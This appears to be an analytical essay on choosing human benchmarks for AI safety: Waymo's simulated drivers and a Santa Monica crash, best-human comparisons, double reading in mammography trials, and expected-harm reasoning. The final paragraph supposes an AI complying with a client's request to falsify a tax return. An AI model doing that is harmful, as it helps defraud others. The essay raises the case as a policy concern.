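In one simulation, the car in front braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake, a total of 1.4 seconds. Across many such runs, it reacted more slowly when the cars were farther apart, as real drivers do.

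Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behavior in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then used the same settings for a third situation, in which a car turns right into the driver's path, and reported a close match with people in a Canadian simulator. When the oncoming car headed straight at the driver at a shallow angle, most of the people in a British simulator crashed, and so did the model, in 82.3% of runs. But when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

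This is good evidence that the model behaves like a person, but weaker evidence that it behaves like a careful one. The people in the simulators were volunteers, and a model that matches them has whatever mix of habits they had, even though Waymo calls it "careful and competent".

### The Santa Monica crash

On January 23, 2026, during the morning drop-off at a school in Santa Monica, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and a Waymo robotaxi hit her. According to Waymo's account in Axios' *Robot vs. human*, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company estimates from its modeling that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Police reported no injuries. If the modeling is right, the robotaxi's quick reaction reduced the energy of the impact by more than 80%.

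Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, told Axios that this was the wrong comparison. He said a careful, competent driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and never needed a panic stop. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check of how much speed mattered. At a constant rate of braking, the distance a car needs to slow from speed v to speed u is proportional to v² − u². The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance could have stopped it completely from √253, or about 16 mph. The modeled human presumably also started at 17 mph but slowed only to 14 mph, and 17² − 14² = 93, which is enough to stop from nearly 10 mph. The true figure for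 the human would be somewhat higher, because a slower car covers less ground before its driver reacts.

So a person who drove past the school at 10 mph could have stopped short of the child despite reacting more slowly than the robotaxi. A robotaxi going slightly slower could have stopped too. Whether Waymo's car met the standard depends on how fast careful people drive past that school at that hour, which the modeled comparison leaves out. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged. The regulator said it would investigate whether the car had exercised appropriate caution.

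NIEON has the same limitation. Kusano and colleagues use it only for conflicts that someone else starts, and leave other risks to Waymo's other tests. Yet Waymo's study of the Chandler crashes suggests that anticipation matters a lot. Waymo's software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any emergency maneuver, for example by slowing to let another car turn. The comparison with NIEON covered only simulations in which a conflict developed.

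Waymo says that ReD can also model a driver who avoids getting into a conflict. That would answer much of Koopman's criticism. But all three situations that Schumann and colleagues used begin with another vehicle doing something unexpected, so they don't test how well the model imitates a person who slows down because children are nearby.

### Judging care in hindsight

After any crash, someone can say that a more careful driver would have gone slower. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by a supporter of automated driving, takes this objection seriously. Professional drivers differ in how cautiously they pass a school, and nobody calls one of them wrong until there is an accident, but software needs instructions beforehand. If every crash counts as proof of insufficient care, no automated vehicle can meet the standard. The essay also warns that companies' explanations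 could become informal rules, and that robotaxis might then avoid any street where a crash would be hard to defend.

The essay replies that the signs of danger in Santa Monica were plain before the child appeared. There were double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children on the sidewalks. Medicine and aviation also judge professionals' decisions afterward, against norms their peers have worked out, and those judgments aren't arbitrary. The essay proposes fixed requirements for extra caution in places regulators can specify in advance, such as school zones during drop-off. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the vehicle perceived and did, and regulators would commit to not treating every bad outcome as a fault.

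That is a sensible division, and regulators could reduce the problem of hindsight further. Robotaxis pass schools every day without hitting anyone, and an assessor could compare their speeds on those trips with the speeds of attentive human drivers on the same streets. The assessor could then judge care without being influenced by knowledge of a crash, but would still have to decide which of those drivers count as careful. The fastest tenth presumably don't, but counting only the slowest tenth would demand more than the law expects of people.

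### When the developer builds the benchmark

Waymo designed NIEON, chose the scenarios, ran the simulations and reported that its software outperformed the model. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the model, and its application to some scenarios, require expert judgment. Such choices can greatly affect the result. When Schumann and colleagues let their simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the hardest oncoming-car test fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. Software that crashed in 60% of those runs would look better than the first simulated driver but worse than the second. Schumann and colleagues chose the lower setting because it reproduced what people did, but a less scrupulous company could weaken its simulated human to make the test easier to pass.

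Waymo has made some choices that put its own system at a disadvantage, such as giving NIEON the best of three maneuvers, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Independence alone wouldn't solve the problem, since the fixed-delay driver in Regulation 157 had official approval and still braked later than ordinary people. Olleja and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested the regulation's models on crashes or near-crashes.

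Both cases call for testing the simulated driver against people the developer didn't select, in dangerous situations as well as everyday traffic. Under the UN guidance, manufacturers should explain their comparator, which would at least give an outside examiner something to test. Waymo has released the research code for ReD, so academics can try such a test now, but the code's license is non-commercial and would not obviously let a rival manufacturer use the model to seek approval for its own vehicles.

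## The case for the best human

Most qualified people can meet the competent and careful standard on a good day. The law can't ask for much more, because there aren't enough exceptional people to do all the work. A hospital network that needs a thousand radiologists can't put the best one in every post, so it has to hire many people of ordinary ability.

Software doesn't have this limit, because copies of a single system that reads scans can fill all thousand posts. If the network could copy a radiologist, it would surely choose the best one. The case for comparing AI systems with the best human is that society may reasonably expect the same standard from a system that developers can copy.

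Copying also spreads mistakes. If a radiologist tends to miss a certain kind of fracture, only her own patients are affected, but a copied system with the same weakness will miss it wherever the system is used. Some respondents to the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence said that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. But a developer who corrects a fault can correct it in every copy, and an improvement that would cost too much for one worker may be worth making for a thousand.

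The argument's weakness is that nobody can copy the best radiologist, so she isn't the real alternative to the AI. In the invented pharmacy example, the AI errs on 10 prescriptions in 10,000, the best worker on 8 and the average worker on 50. If a hundred average workers handle 10,000 prescriptions each per year, they make 5,000 errors. The AI would make 1,000, and a hundred copies of the best worker would make 800. Suppose the chain refuses the AI and gets one as good as the best worker a year later. The delay causes 4,000 extra errors, and the better AI then prevents 200 a year, so it takes twenty years to make up for the delay. A one-week delay would cause about 77 extra errors, which the better AI would make up for in under five months.

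The chain would gain nothing by waiting if it could install the AI now and update it later. So the copying argument is strongest when the developer can make an improvement quickly and would have little reason to make it after release.

### Limits that machines don't share

People forgive many human errors because those errors come from human limits. British courts treat 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a driver to perceive a hazard and respond, and a car at 30 mph covers about 21 meters in that time. Several respondents told the Department for Transport that automated vehicles should meet a higher standard than people, and one suggestion was that they respond in less than 1.6 seconds. The respondents pointed out that these vehicles can take in more information, process it faster and drive without getting tired or distracted. If a machine doesn't have a human limit, it shouldn't be excused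 for the errors that people make because of that limit.

That seems right, but it isn't a reason to choose the best human in particular. A driver who is never tired or distracted roughly matches the competent and careful human, while one who also reacts instantly and sees in every direction is better than any human. The best human falls somewhere between these two.

Machines also have their own limits. Respondents mentioned cameras that work poorly in bad weather, lapses caused by too little computing power, and software that doesn't detect when it has misinterpreted a situation. The fact that machines don't get tired doesn't excuse those failures either.

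### What the public asks for

Many people say they want a self-driving car to be safer than a careful driver. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey in which the research company DG Cities questioned a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. In the survey, 3.7% said they would use a car that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 36.8% for a car that was equally safe, 56.5% for one that was slightly safer and about 75% for one that was much safer.

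Respondents were answering about imaginary cars and may have pictured very different numbers when they read "much safer". Someone could also refuse to ride in a car without wanting to ban it. In a second survey, in February 2025, the share who would support the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled when the vehicles would bring 10% fewer deaths and serious injuries instead of no change. Matching the best human driver would require a much larger improvement.

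The public may also underestimate how dangerous human drivers are. In the December survey, 92% of respondents guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Even if automated cars halved the real number, it would still exceed the average guess. Suraci doesn't report whether the people with the lowest guesses were also the most demanding.

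In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) consider psychological explanations for extreme safety demands. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's judgment even when it performs well. Another is illusory superiority, the tendency of people to think they are better than average. Someone who wrongly believes that she is among the safest tenth of drivers will see a car that is merely safer than average as less safe than her own driving. She may ask for a car as good as the best drivers when she only wants one that drives as well as she does.

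The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) covers the six workshops on the careful and competent standard, which 84 people attended in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most of them thought the average driver was too low a standard, but they didn't agree on a higher one. Some non-drivers in Stirling wanted automated vehicles to beat the top 5% of drivers, while others in the same group thought half of all drivers were already careful and competent. A driving instructor with 22 years' experience proposed an experienced driving instructor as the standard. A non-driver in Leicester argued for leniency, because people don't ban every human from driving after one accident.

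The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterward. But the organizers had shown them a chart that presented it as a "golden standard" above the average driver, and in their report they equated it with "the very best drivers". Some of this support may therefore be for a best-human benchmark, even though the government later declined to set a standard above careful and competent driving. The participants weren't a representative sample, so the percentages can't be generalized to the whole country.

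### The best of several attempts

The usual way to measure the best human is to keep the highest score from several attempts. That score rises with the number of attempts, even if nobody gets any better at the task. If the attempts are independent, the best of n falls on average at this point in the full range of results, ranked from worst to best:

average rank of the best = n / (n + 1)

The next table adds scores, on the assumption that results follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

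| Number of attempts | Average rank of the best | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile | 50.0 |
| 3 | 75th percentile | 58.5 |
| 10 | 91st percentile | 65.4 |
| 100 | 99th percentile | 75.1 |

An AI that scores 60 would usually beat the best of three people and lose to the best of ten. The comparison also depends on how the assessor summarizes the AI's results. Suppose an AI has the same spread of results as people. Its average of 50 would be 8.5 points behind the best of three human attempts. If the assessor instead kept the best of six runs, the AI would average 62.7 and appear to be ahead.

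The top scorer usually can't repeat the result. Suppose the average score is 50, and half of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill and half from luck. Someone who came top of a hundred people with a score of 75 would then average about 62.5 on a second test. The lower figure is the relevant one for the copying argument, because copying a person would reproduce her skill but not her luck. An assessor can estimate that figure by choosing the best performer on one set of tasks and then testing that person on another. This largely answers the objection about luck, though it means testing some people twice.

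### TasteVal's experts

TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design, used the best expert attempt at each task as its baseline. There were 24 attempts at eight tasks, so the baseline was on average the best of three, or about the 75th percentile of experts like these by the formula above. The experts were a strong group, with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. Still, if more experts had attempted each task, one of them might have done better.

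Averaging each model's runs put the models at a disadvantage, but Claude Opus 5.5 still beat the baseline. Its lead was much smaller in the quality of the final result than in computing time. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, it scored 1.14 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.31).

Those intervals account for variation between tasks and between the model's runs, but they treat the human baseline as fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences between the human attempts, so a different set of experts could have produced a considerably different baseline. The result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can outperform the better of a few experts on tasks like these, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform the best researchers in each field.

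The strongest human attempts were also useful as examples. These experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. A developer could learn from that difference even if the model scored higher.

### The drivers who still beat Waymo

TBPN Digest's *Waymo is 5x safer than the average driver* (2026) claims that a few people drive more safely than Waymo's cars. It gives Waymo's rate as 0.75 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 4 for human drivers overall. A married, college-educated woman of 60 who drives a large luxury SUV in Massachusetts on a Tuesday morning supposedly has a rate of about 0.5. The risk is about 40 times as high for a single man of 18 with a drunk-driving record who drives a Dodge Challenger in rural Mississippi at midnight on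 a Saturday.

TBPN Digest attributes the data to the federal road safety regulator, but it doesn't name the original analysis or show the calculation. The woman represents a synthetic group, meaning someone combined several low-risk traits instead of counting the crashes of actual women who fit the description. This can exaggerate how safe the group is. Suppose the usual crash rate is 4 and three traits each go with half the usual rate. Multiplying gives 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.5. But if the third trait is common among people who have the other two, it may not lower the rate any further, and the true rate would be 1, which is worse than Waymo's.

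The comparison also doesn't separate how well the woman drives from the circumstances she drives in. A large SUV protects the people inside it, and driving on a Tuesday morning in Massachusetts is easier than driving on a Saturday night in San Francisco. Waymo's rate covers all the hours its cars operate. Its rate in Phoenix, 0.56, is already close to hers. A fair test would compare the woman and Waymo's cars on the same trips, but the claim comes with no such comparison.

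Even if the figures are right, they are a poor reason to keep Waymo off the road. At 10,000 miles a year, the woman would have about one extra injury crash every 400 years if she switched to a robotaxi. The young man would avoid an injury crash about every five years. She could reasonably prefer to drive herself, but that doesn't justify making him wait for robotaxis.

### Can anyone define the best?

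Some respondents to the Department for Transport's call for evidence shared its doubt that a standard above careful and competent driving could be measured. Others warned that such a standard would raise costs and keep new companies out of the market, or produce cars so cautious that they irritated other road users.

The measurement objection is correct about individual drivers, because a clean record over ten years does little to separate the best drivers from average ones. Waymo equates 170 million miles with 200 human lifetimes of driving, which is 850,000 miles per lifetime, or about 14,000 miles a year over sixty years. At that mileage, 59% of drivers with the average human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark would go ten years without an injury crash, compared with 93% of drivers with a rate of 0.5 injury crashes per million miles.

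The objection is weaker if a regulator chooses people by qualification. It could put fifty driving instructors through the same simulated hazards as the software and require the software to match the 90th percentile of their results. This standard would be measurable, and choosing the percentile in advance would make it less dependent on one lucky run. However, the test would measure how instructors respond to simulated hazards, and someone would still have to check that they crash less than other people. The best people are easier to identify in skills with open competitions. For example, researchers who compare AI systems with champion debaters can use tournament results.

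A harder problem is that no single person is best at everything. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people and AI models on one scale of technical ability, with a "Top Performer" tier above the domain experts. The tier rests on two scores, one from the top player on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, and one from a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI that reached this tier would have matched a combination of two people.

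The lower tiers are unstable too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of experts scored 81.2% and another 69.7%. When the Lab included tests of common sense, its average human scored higher than its domain experts, mainly because the groups had taken different tests.

A composite of different people is a problem for the copying argument mainly when one job needs several abilities at once. If people could be copied, a hospital would copy its best radiologist and a pharmacy its best pharmacist, and neither would need to be good at the other's job. But a regulator who required a young driver's reflexes and an older driver's judgment might be describing a driver who doesn't exist. The regulator could instead compare overall crash rates, which reflect whatever mix of abilities a driver has, but would then need data from far more miles than any one person drives.

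## The case for the supervised expert

A hospital can manage without a perfect radiologist by having two ordinary ones read each scan, since one may catch a tumor the other misses. Much high-stakes work relies on such checks, and an AI system that enters it usually takes over one part while people still do the rest. Because a patient's risk depends on the whole arrangement, the case for the supervised expert is that a fair test compares the arrangement that includes the AI with the old one.

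In the pharmacy example, the AI makes a third as many errors as a trained expert working alone. But if a second person already checks every prescription, the chain makes only 3 errors per 10,000. Replacing both people with the AI would raise that to 10, so the chain would be wrong to do it even though the AI outperforms an expert working alone.

### Four comparisons

The AI and the human can each work alone or under supervision, which gives four comparisons. The figures below come from the pharmacy example, on the assumption that the checker catches nine in ten errors, whether the AI or the human made them.

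| Comparison | Errors per 10,000 | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, expert alone | 10 against 30 | Which does the task better when nobody checks the result |
| AI alone, supervised expert | 10 against 3 | Whether the AI can replace the expert and the checker together |
| Supervised AI, expert alone | 1 against 30 | Whether a workplace with one unchecked expert would gain by switching to the AI and a checker |
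| Supervised AI, supervised expert | 1 against 3 | Whether the AI can take the expert's place while the checker stays |

The last row can't be inferred from the first. An AI that beats the expert when both work alone may do worse when both have a checker, because its errors may be harder to spot. If the checker caught only half of the AI's errors, the chain would make 5 errors per 10,000 with the AI and 3 with the expert.

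Comparing a supervised AI with an unsupervised expert can give the AI credit for the checker's work. Errors fall by 29 in that row, from 30 to 1, but giving the expert a checker would have removed 27 of them.

Most hospitals that already have checks need the last comparison, but they can't use it to predict what would happen if they later removed the checker to save money.

### What a second reader adds

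Breast cancer screening is a good test of this argument because many countries already have two readers examine each mammogram, and health records eventually show many of the cancers they missed. The women screened have no symptoms, and fewer than one in a hundred of the mammograms come from a woman with a detectable cancer.

In Denmark, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. If they disagree, a third, usually one of the most experienced, sees both verdicts and decides. In Norway, if either radiologist gives a suspicious score, the case goes to a meeting. In France, an expert rereads only the mammograms that the first radiologist considered normal, so the expert can catch a missed cancer but not a false alarm.

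Dang, Chazard and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, put the French second reader's contribution at up to 9% of cancers. In Norway, 23% of the cancers found by screening had looked suspicious to only one of the two radiologists, according to Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. A single reader would on average have caught half of those, so the Norwegian second reader adds about 11% or 12%, close to the French figure.

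The most detailed figures come from Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*. They used 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018, and counted 2,033 cancers that doctors diagnosed after the screening or within the next two years. They also ran a commercial AI system on the same images.

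| Who read the mammograms | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared | Women recalled for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 63.5% | 97.7% | 2.8% |
| Second reader | 67.8% | 98.0% | 2.6% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | 74.0% | 97.8% | 2.7% |
| AI alone | 62.6% | 97.7% | 2.8% |

Double reading caught about 210 more cancers than the first readers did, without recalling more women. False alarms didn't rise partly because the third reader recalled only half of the disputed cases.

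Some of the gain comes from the second readers' greater experience. Radiologists with at least ten years' practice did 68% of the second readings but only 12% of the first. Compared with the second readers alone, double reading gained about 6 percentage points instead of 10. That is still about 125 cancers, so even experienced radiologists benefited from having a less experienced colleague read the same images.

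### AI without a radiologist

Early AI systems for breast cancer screening compared poorly with radiologists. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research published up to May 2021. It found that in three studies covering 79,910 women, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together (HealthDay News, 2021). In a press release from The BMJ (2021), the researchers said the evidence was "a long way" from what clinical use required. They asked for studies of AI in combination with radiologists.

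In the Danish study, the AI roughly matched the first readers, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, found almost the same with another company's system, which caught 68.3% of cancers while the first reader caught 68.6%. Both teams set the AI's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the first reader.

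The Danish AI still fell more than 11 points short of double reading. A hospital might lose nothing by replacing its first readers with this system, but if it replaced double reading entirely, it could expect to miss about 230 more cancers in a population of that size.

That gap is probably too large, because the method favors the radiologists. When only the AI flagged a woman, nobody called her back for tests, since radiologists had cleared her years earlier. If her cancer was found more than two years after the screening, the AI's correct warning counted as a false alarm. When Kühl and colleagues added cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the AI caught 35.1% and the first readers 31.5%. The same bias must also favor double reading, because its results determined which women had further tests.

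An AI can appear to beat double reading if it is allowed more false alarms. In the Norwegian study, the AI gave its highest risk score to 79.9% of the cancers, whereas double reading had found 75.7%. But it also gave that score to 9.1% of the women without cancer, and the first reader had flagged only 2.4% of them. At that threshold, the AI caught 80.9% of cancers in the densest breasts, where tumors are hard to see, compared with 62.8% for double reading. In the least dense breasts, double reading caught 93.5% and the AI 79.3%. A program that switched entirely to the AI could therefore find more cancers overall but miss more in women with the least dense breasts.

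The AI and the radiologists also found different cancers. The Danish AI and the first reader disagreed on 23% of all cancers, with one catching what the other missed. This is a good reason to use them together, but it doesn't show how radiologists would behave when they can see the AI's result.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, tested radiologists and AI working together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, presents the trial's final results. The trial assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to screening in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

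The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due. These include cancers that the readers missed and others that grew quickly afterward. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, or 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial allowed the AI-supported rate to be up to 20% higher, a ratio of 1.20, so the result passed narrowly. This result doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

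Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms in both groups. Together with the number of interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of about 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers in the two years that followed. Some of the extra cancers found at screening would probably have appeared later. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell how many were of each kind.

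AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If that figure counts readings, about seven in eight mammograms had only one human reader. The reduction matters because breast radiologists are scarce. The trial is strong evidence that a well-designed arrangement can do without many second readings.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it is not evidence for AI alone. Business Standard's *Can AI catch breast cancer earlier?* (2026) reported that the researchers describe the AI as a support tool and not a substitute. The trial also had no third group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks. Such a group would have shown whether dropping the second reader made screening worse in a way that the AI's help offset.

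A British trial is testing a simpler change, in which software replaces the second human reader and one person still reads each mammogram. The trial will enroll 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

Trials like these may also miss slow changes in the people who remain. Kühl and colleagues point out that Danish radiologists gain experience as first readers before they become second readers. Radiologists with less than five years' practice did more than half of the first readings. If an AI takes over first reading, the arrangement might work well for a decade and then run short of experienced people to supervise the AI.

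### The same supervisor for everyone

The Swedish trial compared AI support with an established routine. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers instead designed a new form of supervision and applied it to both human clinicians and a version of AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms.

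The experiment used 60 invented cases and had three steps:

1. An actor playing the patient had a text conversation with the AI, with a physician early in their career, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of them was allowed to tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. Each then wrote up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient.
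2. A more experienced physician, who didn't know whether a person or the AI had written it, edited the file. This physician then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.
3. Other physicians rated the results before and after the edits.

The raters gave the combined work of the interviewer and the supervisor a favorable overall rating in 68.3% of cases when the interviewer was the AI, 43.3% when it was a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and 35.0% when it was an early-career physician. An automated rater judged the leading diagnosis correct in 81.7%, 63.3% and 53.3% of cases respectively.

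Giving everyone the same supervision makes it easier to attribute the differences to the interviewers, but it doesn't make the conditions equally suitable for them. Google built this workflow for an AI. The clinicians had no special training in it, and the physicians among them were used to discussing a diagnosis with the patient as they went along. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Alphabet, say that the study probably underestimates clinicians and doesn't reproduce any real form of medical supervision. The study is good evidence that the AI can do this job under a physician's review. To show that the AI should replace a nurse practitioner, someone would have to compare it with nurse practitioners under their usual supervision.

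The supervisors' contribution was also surprisingly small. Their edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%, while their edits to the early-career physicians' diagnoses improved them in 20%. Part of this difference may be statistical, since the better a diagnosis is, the less room it has to improve and the more it has to get worse. The supervisors also had no training in the task, and the raters may have disagreed with them about what counted as an improvement. Still, a physician's approval doesn't by itself make a supervised system safer than an unsupervised one.

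A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), used much closer supervision. AMIE interviewed real patients up to five days before a clinic visit, and a physician watched every conversation live by video. This precaution is sensible in a first trial, but a good safety record under those conditions would reflect both AMIE and the physician. A clinic that wanted the same record would have to keep paying someone to watch.

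### When nobody knows the right answer

Mistakes in judging contract bids may never be discovered, unlike missed cancers, which are often found eventually. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the supervised comparison to government tenders. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Normally two officials score each bid separately, then settle their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials.

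There is no answer key for bids, so Lee and colleagues define the marginal risk as a difference between two pairs:

marginal risk = risk with the AI and a human − risk with two humans

They measured how often the members of each pair were inconsistent with each other on 200 synthetic bids. The rate was 2.8% for the AI-human pair and 3.0% for the human pair, so the marginal risk was −0.2 percentage points. They also required inconsistency to stay below 5%. They concluded that the agency could safely adopt the AI.

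The comparator is right, because the agency has to choose between those two pairs. The evidence for the conclusion is much weaker. On 200 bids, 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid. The 5% limit applied to the AI pair's total inconsistency, so the AI pair could have been inconsistent two-thirds more often than the human pair and still passed.

Agreement is also a doubtful measure of safety. Two reviewers who share a prejudice against small suppliers will agree with each other. A second reviewer is useful partly because he or she sometimes disagrees with the first, and one who always agreed would find nothing the first had missed. In Norwegian screening, nearly a quarter of the cancers found came from cases in which only one of the two radiologists saw something suspicious.

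Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by not training the AI on past decisions, since such training might have taught it to imitate the officials. A stronger test would be to plant known faults, such as a missing certificate or a price that doesn't add up, in some of the synthetic bids and count how many each pair catches.

### Does the standard protect incumbents?

A company with a new AI system could object that the system has to match a whole team that never had to prove it was safe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many existing human workflows were never rigorously validated. The existing team may even supply the answers against which the AI is scored, as the Danish radiologists did.

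This is a good objection to some ways of applying the standard. It would be unfair to reject the Danish AI as a first reader because it can't match two radiologists and an arbitrator, since human first readers can't either. A fair test would give the AI the same colleagues that a human first reader has. It would also measure how well double reading works in practice, including on busy days, instead of assuming that the written procedure always works. A randomized trial removes much of the answer-key problem, because each group's own verdicts determine who has further tests. The MASAI trial met these conditions, and the AI it tested passed.

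The Google study shows that the advantage can also go to the AI, since its developer designed the supervision and the human clinicians had to adapt. The standard tends to favor whoever designs the arrangement, so a regulator should ask whether each side worked under checks that suited it.

### People without a supervised expert

*Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a review of validation studies, notes that most mammograms in Brazil have only one reader and that radiologists are scarce worldwide. If Brazilian regulators required an AI to match double reading, they could keep out a system that would improve on the single reading that most women get.

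The argument for comparing arrangements doesn't require this. Under it, a regulator should look at the arrangement that the AI would change, which in much of Brazil is one radiologist. An AI could join that radiologist instead of replacing one. Dang and colleagues had twelve radiologists read 314 mammograms with and without AI help. On average, the radiologists caught 70% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, with no more false alarms. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and more than a fifth of the breasts in the test had suspicious findings, far more than in real screening. The result is encouraging but not enough to predict the benefit in a Brazilian clinic.

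Where there is no radiologist, even an AI that misses more than a third of cancers could find many that would otherwise go unnoticed. But fewer than one in five of the women the Danish AI flagged were diagnosed with cancer within two years, and the rest would have needed further tests to rule it out. A region without radiologists may also lack the people and equipment for those tests.

If a regulator approves an AI for such places, a hospital that now has two readers could buy the same system and cite the approval as a reason to dismiss both. The regulator can limit this risk by approving the system for a specific role, such as second reader or sole reader where no radiologist is available, and requiring new evidence before a hospital uses it in a different role.

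## The case against any human benchmark

Critics of human benchmarks argue that comparing error rates leaves out too much, even when a regulator has picked the right people and the right role. People may use an AI system far more often than they used the workers it replaces. Its mistakes may be worse than theirs, and every copy may make the same mistake at once. On this view, a regulator should ask how much harm a system will do, whether or not humans do more.

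### Rate, volume and severity

The expected harm from a system depends on more than its error rate:

expected harm = error rate × number of uses × average severity

Severity is the average harm from one error, measured in money, injuries or anything else that matters. If an AI does the same work that people used to do, and its errors are no more severe, comparing error rates is enough. It isn't enough when the AI is so cheap that people use it for much more. In the invented figures below, an AI gives legal advice with half the error rate of lawyers.

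| Who gives the advice | Error rate | Answers per year | Average cost of an error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 2% | 100,000 | $1,000 | $2 million |
| AI, same number of answers | 1% | 100,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| AI, ten times as many answers | 1% | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| AI, ten times as many answers and costlier errors | 1% | 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $20 million |

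The AI has a lower error rate than the lawyers in every row, but in the last row it does ten times as much harm. To bring that harm down to the lawyers' $2 million, it would need an error rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of theirs.

A defender of human benchmarks can reply that most of the extra answers go to people who would otherwise have had no lawyer. If a correct answer is worth $50 to them, the 900,000 extra answers in the last row produce about $45 million in benefits and $18 million in harm. So heavy use alone isn't an objection to an AI. The objection is much stronger when the harm falls on people who don't share the benefit, such as pedestrians near a robotaxi or victims of a fraud that an AI helped commit.

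### One fault in every copy

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are spread over the year or happen all at once because every copy of the system has the same fault.

In the pharmacy example, a hundred average workers make about 5,000 errors a year on a million prescriptions. If their errors are independent, the total will fall between about 4,860 and 5,140 in 19 years out of 20. An AI might make only 1,000 errors in a normal year, but once every ten years, on average, a faulty update makes it misread a common abbreviation in every shop, and it makes 41,000 errors that year. Its long-run average is also 5,000 (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 41,000), so by the average-human standard it is as safe as the workers.

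Whether the clustering matters depends on what the errors do. If each error costs a large chain a $20 refund, the chain may not mind paying most of the refunds in a single year. But clustering matters if 1,825 of the errors each year poison someone, an average of five a day, and the local hospitals have enough antidote for ten patients a day. If the poisonings are independent, more than ten will occur on about five days a year, and about eight patients a year will go without antidote. If all 1,825 happen within five days, 1,775 patients will go without. The number of errors is the same, but their average severity is far higher because the hospitals run out of antidote.

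People share faults too. A hundred pharmacists may all confuse two drugs with similar names, or follow the same mistaken guideline. The chain could also use two unrelated AI systems, each in half its shops, which would roughly halve the damage from any one fault but nearly double the chance of a fault in a given year. A regulator concerned about clustering can therefore keep the human comparison for average performance and separately limit the damage on the worst plausible day.

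### Dishonest instructions

A system can cause harm by doing exactly what someone tells it to. An accountant may refuse to falsify a tax return even if the client insists, while an AI that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than the accountant may comply.

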